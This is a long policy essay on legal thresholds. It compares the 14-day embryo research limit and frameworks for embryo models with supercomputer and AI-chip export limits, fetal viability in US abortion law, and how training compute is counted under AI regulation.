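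Some rival groups had genetically altered their cells, and critics said the results looked quite unlike embryos. Darius Widera, a stem cell biologist not involved in the work, said Hanna's models contained most of the cell types of a developing embryo. The models were still imperfect copies. Shahbazi and Pasque conclude that models only partly reproduce particular stages, and that they complement research on embryos without replacing it.

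Hanna's team had grown its models for about eight days. A regulator who counted days from when the cells were mixed would have allowed six more, while one who looked for the anatomy of a two-week embryo would have stopped the work immediately. Counting days is even less useful for other kinds of model. Some imitate a later stage directly and skip the earlier ones, so their age in days is almost no guide to how developed they are. The date was a good proxy only because every embryo began the same way and developed on roughly the same timetable.

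This is substitution, as with compute thresholds, because researchers can study the third week of human development in a way the 14-day rule does not cover. They had other reasons to use embryo models. Donated embryos are scarce, while a laboratory can make models by the thousand, which suits them to jobs such as testing whether a drug harms early development. But the legal limit on embryos made models more attractive, as Moris and colleagues make fairly clear when they describe models as an alternative for a field held back by ethical and technical limits.

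Whether a given model counts as an embryo in law is uncertain in many countries, including Britain. The Nuffield Council has urged Parliament to settle the matter by separating models from embryos in legislation. In PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, it also calls for measures to stop anyone from placing a model in the womb of a woman or an animal, and from developing a model that can feel pain or has awareness. (SCBEM stands for "stem-cell-based embryo model".)

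British scientists have a voluntary code of practice for embryo models, which PET and the University of Cambridge published in July 2024. It bars transferring a model to a womb and has a committee review each project, including how long the researchers may keep a model growing, but it sets no general limit in days. A voluntary code can adapt quickly to a technique that changes every year, but breaking it does not carry the criminal penalties that back Britain's 14-day limit on embryos.

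### Judging a model by what it could become

If a model has no age, a regulator might ask whether it could develop into a person. The ISSCR tried this in 2016, when it extended the 14-day limit to embryo-like structures with "human organismal potential". Chan shows that this test is hard to apply, because reviewers can tell whether a structure has that potential only by letting it develop past the stage at which the potential would show, and the limit is meant to prevent that development.

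The society's 2021 guidelines used the types of cell in a model, which reviewers could see, as a proxy for its potential. An "integrated" model contained the kinds of cell that form the placenta and other supporting tissues, so it might conceivably implant and grow. A "non-integrated" model lacked these cells and could not make them. Integrated models faced stricter review. The distinction lasted about four years. PET reports that it came from work on mouse cells, and that newer experiments suggested, to researchers' surprise, that these supporting cells develop quite differently in humans.

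In April 2025 an ISSCR working group recommended dropping the distinction, and the society did so later that year. Every three-dimensional model now needs specialised review, which should be more thorough for more complex models, and researchers must say in advance how long they will grow it. The working group also recommended a complete ban on transferring a human model to any uterus, human or animal, and on growing one in an artificial system meant to bring it to viability. It defined viability as survival outside the artificial structure, a definition that improvements in neonatal care may make harder to apply.

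These bans are much easier to apply than a test of potential, because they concern what a scientist does. An inspector can establish from records whether a scientist placed a model in a womb, regardless of what the model might have become. The bans do not specify how far a model may develop in a dish, as the 14-day rule did for embryos.

Another way around Chan's paradox is to test animal models instead of human ones. In 2023 Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed in *Cell* that a human model should count as an embryo once it has the potential to form a fetus. Regulators could judge that potential by whether equivalent models made from animal cells grow into live, fertile animals. This avoids the forbidden experiment, but it depends on human models behaving like those of other species. The ISSCR had relied on evidence from mice for its 2021 distinction, and human cells behaved differently.

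Other writers would judge an embryo model by its current features, not its potential. John Aach and colleagues warned that a synthetic structure might acquire "morally concerning properties", such as the capacity for pain, without passing through the usual stages of an embryo. They wanted limits tied to those properties. Chan objects that this misidentifies what people were worried about. Mice feel pain, and the law lets scientists experiment on them under welfare rules, yet few people would accept those rules as enough for human embryos. In her view, the law gives embryos a special status that has as much to do with their place in society as with anything they can do or feel.

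### The two-tier framework

De Los Angeles, Bayne and colleagues proposed the most developed scheme based on features in *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (*Cell*, January 2026). Their fixed principle is that no model should ever gain the capacity for sentience, which they define as the ability to experience sensory inputs such as pain. They set two limits well short of sentience.

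Under Tier 1, researchers must stop when the neural tube closes. This hollow tube of tissue later becomes the brain and spinal cord. They must also stop if the model shows both limb buds and a specified number of somites, the paired blocks of tissue that form the vertebrae and back muscles. An embryo reaches this stage at about day 28. Tier 2 would allow work up to the equivalent of day 56, under greater oversight. According to the framework, even day 56 is well before the earliest point at which anyone seriously argues that sentience could begin.

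The Act of 1990 relies mainly on a date, with a biological marker as a backup. Under this framework, reviewers instead translate a model's features into an equivalent day, so it does not matter that the model was never fertilised. Because the framework uses more than one feature, a model built without a proper neural tube would still reach the limit if it grew somites and limb buds.

But models, unlike embryos, need not develop these features in a dependable order. A scientist studying the brain could design a structure that grows a lot of nervous tissue but no limbs and no closed tube. It would reach neither Tier 1 marker, although it might be closer to sentience than an ordinary 28-day embryo. The fixed principle would still forbid letting it become sentient, but nobody has a reliable test for sentience in a clump of cells, so reviewers would have to judge the case themselves. Aach and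 colleagues had warned about this kind of mismatch years earlier.

De Los Angeles and colleagues acknowledge that some people's concerns go beyond sentience. The framework offers little to somebody who objects to making a human-like embryo at all, or to Chan, who doubts that sentience was ever the main issue. Its supporters may answer that a limit has to rest on something reviewers can look for, and that two decades of arguing about what an embryo *is* have produced no better candidate. The debate is still moving. In September 2026 Naomi Moris and colleagues put forward another ethical framework for human models, as Starr (2026) reports in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*

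### The case for about four weeks

For real embryos, most proposals to change the law keep a fixed number of days and roughly double it. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. The HFEA recommended the same limit for Britain in 2024, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished a long review of the rule and supported a maximum of 30 days.

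The argument for a four-week limit is mostly about access. Scientists can study embryos in a dish until day 14, and tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions from about day 28. Researchers call the period in between the "black box". During this period the organs begin to form and many congenital conditions, such as spina bifida, arise. Greely would base the limit chiefly on when scientists need cultured embryos because they can hardly get any others, which he puts at the first four or five weeks.

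That is a different kind of reason from Warnock's. Her committee looked for a point before which the embryo was not yet an individual and could not feel anything. A limit based on need has little to do with the embryo itself, and it would logically have to come down again if donated tissue became plentiful or models became good enough to replace embryos. It may still be sensible, but its defenders would have to argue that the benefits outweigh whatever moral weight a four-week embryo has, and they would need some view of how much that is.

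| Limit | Applies to | Where research must stop | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act of 1990 | Embryos | 14 days, or the primitive streak if earlier | Individuality; a margin before any possible pain |
| ISSCR, 2021 | Embryos | No fixed day; case-by-case review | Scientific need, national law and public support |
| Greely | Embryos | Four or five weeks | When other embryos are very hard to obtain |
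| Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Embryos | 30 days, with a set limit for each project | Expected benefit, under strict conditions |
| De Los Angeles and colleagues, Tier 1 | Models | Neural tube closure, or somites and limb buds (about day 28) | A wide margin before sentience |
| De Los Angeles and colleagues, Tier 2 | Models | Equivalent of day 56 | A narrower margin, with more oversight |

### The case for keeping 14 days

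Many people accepted embryo research only because scientists had agreed to a firm limit. If Parliament extends that limit at the scientists' request, those people may reasonably question whether the agreement meant anything. Defenders of the rule had for years cited the limit as the reason not to fear a slippery slope. The Nuffield Council's 2025 briefing acknowledges that an extension of even a few days could erode trust, because anyone who feared a slippery slope would take it as proof.

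Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, goes further in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, published on the day of the Nuffield announcement. She notes that the limit forbade something no scientist could do when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists began to call for an extension once they could nearly do it. She wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or just a signal to the public that some things were off limits.

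Smajdor is right about the first 25 years. Scientists gave up nothing in 1990 and gained a licensing system, at a time when MPs had recently voted for a ban. But the rule has constrained scientists since 2016. According to the 2025 briefing, laboratories have probably been able to culture embryos past day 14 for almost a decade, yet the teams that came nearest destroyed their embryos. Smajdor's criticism will be stronger if Parliament adopts a 30-day limit and researchers ask for 45 days as soon as they reach day 30.

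Chan answers the slippery-slope worry by comparing the limit to a fence. People can look at the ground beyond it before deciding whether to move it, and moving it once does not oblige them to move it again. She adds that some changes that opponents once called slippery slopes, such as votes for women, now look like moral progress. This shows that a limit may be moved for good reasons, which few of her opponents would deny. They worry that the people asking to move the fence are always the ones who want to cross it, so it only ever moves in one direction. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, accepts part of this. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, he says that scientific possibility is not a sufficient reason to change the law, but is a reason to ask whether it should change.

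Some critics want better evidence before extending the limit. Research on days 7 to 14 became possible only in 2016 and is still at an early stage, and a dish may imitate the womb too poorly for research on later embryos to reveal much. A Nuffield workshop in 2017 found no strong grounds to expect rapid progress from a longer limit. Smajdor notes that the promises of benefit come from scientists who stand to gain from the change, and that earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. This case for waiting seems the most persuasive objection to moving the limit now. Supporters can reply that nobody will learn what embryo research could show about the third and fourth weeks while that research is a crime. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, a co-author of the two-tier framework, welcomed the 30-day proposal because so much about this period remains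 unknown.

Both sides also cite public opinion. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48% wanted to extend the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it and 10% wanted to ban embryo research, with the rest unsure. The campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA, which had held a consultation on changing the law, of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" to looser safeguards on embryo experiments. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so even a lopsided response may mostly reflect how well one side organised. The poll is better evidence of general opinion, but it is nine years old, and most respondents had probably never thought about the subject.

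Participants in the Nuffield Council's public dialogue, which included a citizens' summit of 110 people, asked for a clear limit in law and continued oversight. The Council's proposal is meant to provide both. Parliament would set the 30-day maximum, and researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific stopping point for each project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. A team studying an event on day 19, for example, could not continue to day 30 merely because its embryos were still alive.

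## Thresholds for supercomputers, AI chips and fetal viability

Few technologies develop as steadily as an embryo. American officials restricted exports of computers above a performance threshold, which they had to keep raising. They later set thresholds for AI chips, and Nvidia, the leading maker, designed products to stay under them. The US Supreme Court tied the right to abortion to viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, and that point moved earlier as hospitals got better at keeping premature babies alive.

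### Supercomputers

Scientists use the same kinds of computer to forecast the weather and to simulate a nuclear explosion. From 1991 to 2006, the US government used a formula called "composite theoretical performance" to decide which of these machines needed an export licence. Exporters calculated the processors' theoretical maximum performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), without running a program. Officials wanted a single number that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

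*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limits changed. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The table gives the general limit up to 1994 and after that the limit for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The March 2000 figure comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

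| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| March 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

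The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials based the later values largely on what computer makers were about to sell. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that in the summer of 2000 officials expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 190,000 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, a military buyer in China would have needed a licence for any of them.

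The military uses of a given machine had not changed in the meantime. A Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that machines of 2,000 MTOPS could help design nuclear warheads, although a designer could manage without them. A warhead program that ran on such a machine in 1996 would still run on it in 2002, when the limit was 95 times higher. The auditors counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 in the range between 20,000 and 28,000 that the August 2000 change opened up. The president's report justifying the change covered only 22.

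Setting the limit to follow the market was defensible, because an American licence requirement mostly loses American companies sales if anyone can buy the computer in a shop in Singapore. But a limit set this way reflects which machines the government thinks it can still control, so it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit at the time. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, cautioned that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically. But the laboratory believed that the expertise to build one was available worldwide, including in China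 and India.

As early as 1995, a Stanford study commissioned by the government concluded that MTOPS was a poor benchmark for export control. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but a 1998 statute required him to keep them.

The government replaced the measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons. Ordinary processors had gained instructions for sound and video that work on many short numbers at once. The old formula counted these operations, which do little for scientific computing, so it could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a row of long numbers and mattered most for national security. It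 had also become hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's trade secrets, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ.

R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The limit was 0.75. An ordinary AMD Opteron processor of the time had an R of 0.0052, so it contributed 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156. A Cray XT3 supercomputer, which joined such processors through its own specialised network, reached the limit with about 480 of them.

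If the buyer connected the same processors with standard Ethernet cables, however, the new formula counted only the fastest single box. A cluster of ten thousand boxes with four Opterons each scored 0.00624, the same as one box. The formula thus left out such clusters and limited the controls to machines that exporters could still withhold. The bureau was open about this, and explained that the 0.75 limit took account of Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

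The limit still needed raising under the new measure, and governments agreed to an increase in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Officials also lost track of some of the old numbers. They acknowledged in the 2006 rule that they had repeatedly overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on licence processing when they raised the main limit. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s.

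### AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a similar approach to individual chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) targeted chips that China could use to train advanced AI. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the rule required a licence for China only if a chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and also scored at least 4,800 for processing power.

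The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes a second. The chip narrowly met both conditions, which suggests that officials set the thresholds with the A100 in mind.

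Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid them by selling chips that met just one. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second but the same computing speed. The H800 was a similar variant of the newer and much faster H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was legal. The chips were also useful to buyers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

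The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new rule, issued that October, dropped the condition on links, so a score of 4,800, now called total processing performance, was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a total of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together.

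A second band covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, which a company could send to China only after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days in case it refused. Chips fell into this band if they had either a total between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The table applies both rules to scores calculated from the chips' published specifications.

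| Nvidia chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Total performance | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Free | Restricted |
| L4 | 64 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |
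| L20 | 64 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Free | Free |
| L2 | 64 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Free | Free |

The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so removing the condition on links was enough to catch them, although Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density threshold would capture them. The density threshold was needed to catch small, efficient chips such as the L4.

Within weeks of the new rule, details emerged of three more Nvidia chips for China, the last three in the table. The H20 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold for total performance, the L20 is about 2% below the 3.2 threshold for density, and the L2 is 3.5% below the 1,600 threshold for total performance. This is a clear case of bunching, with each chip just below a different threshold. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a total just above 2,400 could escape both bands only if it was larger than 1,500 square millimetres,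 nearly twice the size of an H100. So Nvidia could hardly have built a stronger unrestricted chip than the H20 from a single piece of silicon.

Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave it faster memory than the original H100 had. A chip used to answer users' questions often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was considerably better at this work than one would expect from its score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips that matched its memory or link speed.

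In January 2026, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for China but replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau's examples are Nvidia's H200, which scores 15,832 and 4,800 on the two measures, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900 and 6,000. The bureau seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips, the reverse of 2022, when Nvidia fitted its chips to the rule. The limit on total performance is less than 1% above the MI325X's score.

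As conditions of these sales, an American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and a company's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The new limits reflect a political decision to sell more, not a failure of the old measure. An H200 has more than three times the total performance that first triggered controls in 2022.

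As of December 2026, the 2023 measures still determine which chips need a licence, and the January limits determine how officials treat applications for China. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) confirmed that chips in both bands still need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere.

A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, addresses companies that rent chips without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 of total performance. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which would take roughly five months at full speed on 16-bit numbers to perform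 the 10^25 operations of the EU's training threshold. The rule also extends the chip controls to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

The bureau had acknowledged the rental problem in October 2023, so closing the gap took three years. Operators may already have a way to stay under the new threshold. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

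### Fetal viability

In January 1973, the Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* that the US Constitution protected a right to abortion, and that a state could ban it only after viability, with exceptions for the woman's life and health. The Court defined a viable fetus as one potentially able to live outside the womb, even with artificial help. It noted that doctors usually placed viability at about 28 weeks of pregnancy, but that it could come as early as 24.

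The legal test was viability, and the number of weeks only described medical practice. In 1976 the Court declined to require a fixed number of weeks, and in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) it held that neither legislatures nor courts could make any single factor, such as weeks or fetal weight, decisive. The attending doctor had to judge whether the particular fetus had a reasonable likelihood of sustained survival. The line could therefore move without a new law or ruling. By 1992 the Court was saying that viability sometimes occurred at 23 or 24 weeks. Because neonatal care had improved, states could ban abortion four or five weeks earlier in pregnancy.

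Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had objected to this in 1983, in her dissent in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health*. *Roe* also let states regulate abortion to protect the woman's health, but only from about the end of the first trimester, because until then abortion was safer than childbirth. She argued that this threshold would move later as abortion became safer, while better neonatal care would move viability earlier, putting *Roe* "on a collision course with itself". The first shift was already visible in *Akron*, where the majority struck down a requirement to perform later abortions in hospitals, partly because clinics could now do many of them safely.

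O'Connor thought that viability in the first three months might be possible in the not too distant future. She also argued that, regardless of whether that happened, the line had been in the wrong place from the start, because if the state has an interest in potential life, that potential is no less in the first weeks than at viability.

Justice Harry Blackmun, who had written *Roe*, answered the forecast in 1989. Citing the American Medical Association, he argued that before an anatomical threshold at about 23 or 24 weeks, a fetus's organs were too immature to keep it alive, and he called predictions of much earlier viability "pure science fiction". So far he has been closer to the truth than O'Connor, though too confident. Edward Bell and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2022 that 30% of babies born at 22 weeks in a group of American hospitals and given active treatment survived to go home.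 In three decades, viability has moved to a week or two before Blackmun's threshold, which is still far from the first three months of pregnancy.

The Court gave a different answer in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in an opinion that O'Connor co-wrote. It abandoned *Roe*'s three-stage scheme, and with it one of the two colliding lines, but kept viability. Under the opinion's reasoning, the state's interest could outweigh the woman's choice once the fetus could live independently of her, and a change in the date of viability did not undermine that principle. The opinion also defended viability as more workable than any alternative, and suggested that a woman who had not acted by then had in some sense accepted the state's intervention.

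This is a good answer to the complaint that the date moves, but a weaker one to O'Connor's deeper objection. A fetus's independence from the woman may well matter morally, but viability also depends on the machines doctors have, because it measures whether they could use those machines to keep the fetus alive without her.

The majority emphasized this in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which overruled *Roe* and *Casey* on 24 June 2022 and upheld Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in the majority opinion that viability varies with the quality of nearby hospitals, so the same fetus might be viable in a large city but not in a remote area. He added that doctors can estimate only a probability of survival, and that the Court had never specified how high that probability must be.

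Five justices ended the viability rule by holding that the Constitution contains no right to abortion, and they would have done so even if better incubators had not moved viability earlier than 28 weeks. The earlier date gave them an argument, but it had had little practical effect, since only about 1% of American abortions take place at or after 21 weeks. Viability is still a legal threshold in Ohio, where voters put it into the state constitution in 2023, again leaving the judgment to the treating doctor.

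### Fixed and floating lines

Each time ordinary machines overtook the supercomputer limit, American companies lost sales and lobbied until it was raised. No such lobby exists to correct a training-compute threshold that becomes outdated, because the companies that fall below it save money and the people at risk may not know that anything has changed.

Nvidia could design a chip to fall 1.3% below a threshold because the bureau had published an exact formula that engineers could apply before they built anything. Nobody could aim just short of viability in this way, because no one knew exactly in advance when a fetus would become viable. The Pennsylvania law that the Court struck down as too vague in *Colautti* exposed doctors to criminal penalties if they misjudged whether a fetus "may be viable". A regulator who makes a threshold vague to prevent gaming creates the same kind of risk for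 people who are trying to comply.

Viability also had an advantage over the two export limits, because it kept up with technology without revision. An indexed threshold, whose value follows some outside measurement, works similarly. But the measurement may move for reasons unrelated to what lawmakers care about, as O'Connor believed viability did. The EU's floating definition of high-impact capabilities carries the same risk. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might stop meeting the definition because a rival had released a stronger model, even though the first would be as dangerous as before.

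## Limits on training compute

Developers have to estimate the total training compute that the EU and American thresholds refer to, using either the model's design or the chips that trained it. They also have to decide which computation to count. Both tasks were easy when training meant one long run on a fixed collection of text. Developers now build models in several stages, often with the help of other models, and some of what makes a model capable adds little to the total.

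### Counting the operations

The usual estimate multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it reads:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

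Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from July 2024, for anyone to do the calculation. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

nearly four times the EU threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to this.

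The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the time its chips ran by their top speed, and then by the share of that speed they actually reached. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and said that they reached 38% to 43% of it. At 40%, the total is

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25,

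about 16% more than the first estimate. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4-fold. They would have developers report both figures and compare the geometric mean with the threshold, which for Llama is 4.1 × 10^25. The hardware figure normally includes everything the chips did, so a large gap between the two may mean that a developer has left something out.

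Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the first method's formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Entering the larger number would give 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times too many. The table applies the formula to figures that developers have published.

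| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, unreleased) | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8.2 × 10^23 |

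### What the EU's total includes

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111 describes this as the computation used for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Developers also use computation for failed experiments, training helper models and filtering data, which the recital does not mention.

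Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission as outside experts and do not speak for it, propose counting by default all compute that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it either updates those parameters itself or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

They apply this to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from it took about 10^11. A regulator who counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The proposal counts both, because the games reflected the program's ability at the time and would have been of little use for training a different program.

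Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a harder case. One stage of its training uses pairs of better and worse answers. A pool of models writes the answers, and another model, such as GPT-4o, grades them. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to write and grade the answers, because another developer could reuse the finished pairs, but would count the compute used to train Tülu on them. The distinction is workable, but it fits poorly with the recital, which lists synthetic data generation with no exception for reusable data.

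They would also excuse developers from tracking minor techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. The experts chose 20% because it is slightly more than the typical measurement error and small compared with the tenfold gaps between thresholds. The exemption would be reasonable if an operation contributed about as much to a model in one stage of training as in any other.

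### Capability that the count misses

Because algorithms improve, a given number of operations yields a stronger model each year. DeepSeek released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1 405B came out and trained it with less than a tenth as many operations. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 51% for the Llama model. Yet only the Llama model exceeds the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

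Some of that gain came from distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used one of its own reasoning models to teach V3. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The essay also points out that rules on compute typically count only the student's training, although what the student can learn depends largely on the teacher.

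Whether Meta's Llama 4 Maverick exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 operations depends on whether the count includes labelling by its teacher model, Behemoth. Training Maverick itself took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. Training Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10^25 if Meta used the full 30 trillion tokens. To label Maverick's 22 trillion tokens, Behemoth would have needed two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.3 × 10^25 in total, which alone exceeds the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher's labelling towards the student's total. But Meta trained the two models together and got most of the labels as a by-product of training Behemoth, so that computation could be assigned to either model.

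The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later changes to an existing model, but it doesn't mention the compute used for a separate teacher model.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, adds fewer operations than distillation can. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the training text for phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, which it considers an extreme case. Leaving it out would understate the total by a fifth. The effect on capability can be much larger. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics,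 after fine-tuning on good synthetic data, which took only about 2% of its original training compute. Such gains tend to be narrow, since the small model gets better at school mathematics but not much else.

Developers now also use models to build practice environments for other models, including tasks, tools and marking schemes, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2. Other models serve as "reward models", which score the answers of the model being trained during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that rules on compute do not cover most of this work.

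Reinforcement learning counts under both laws, but an operation spent on it can improve a model far more than an operation of pretraining. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, with o1, the reasoning model that followed it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they scored 50% and 95%. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, but Epoch AI's best guess is that it built o1 on GPT-4o using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement, because o1 also computed for longer when it answered.

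If the guess is right, the stage that turned GPT-4o into o1 used too little compute to require detailed tracking under the 20% allowance that Erben and colleagues propose. DeepSeek, which disclosed its training methods, made its reasoning model R1 from V3 with roughly a fifth more compute, for a total of about 4 × 10^24 operations. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, 20 points above Llama 3.1 405B, with about a ninth of its compute.

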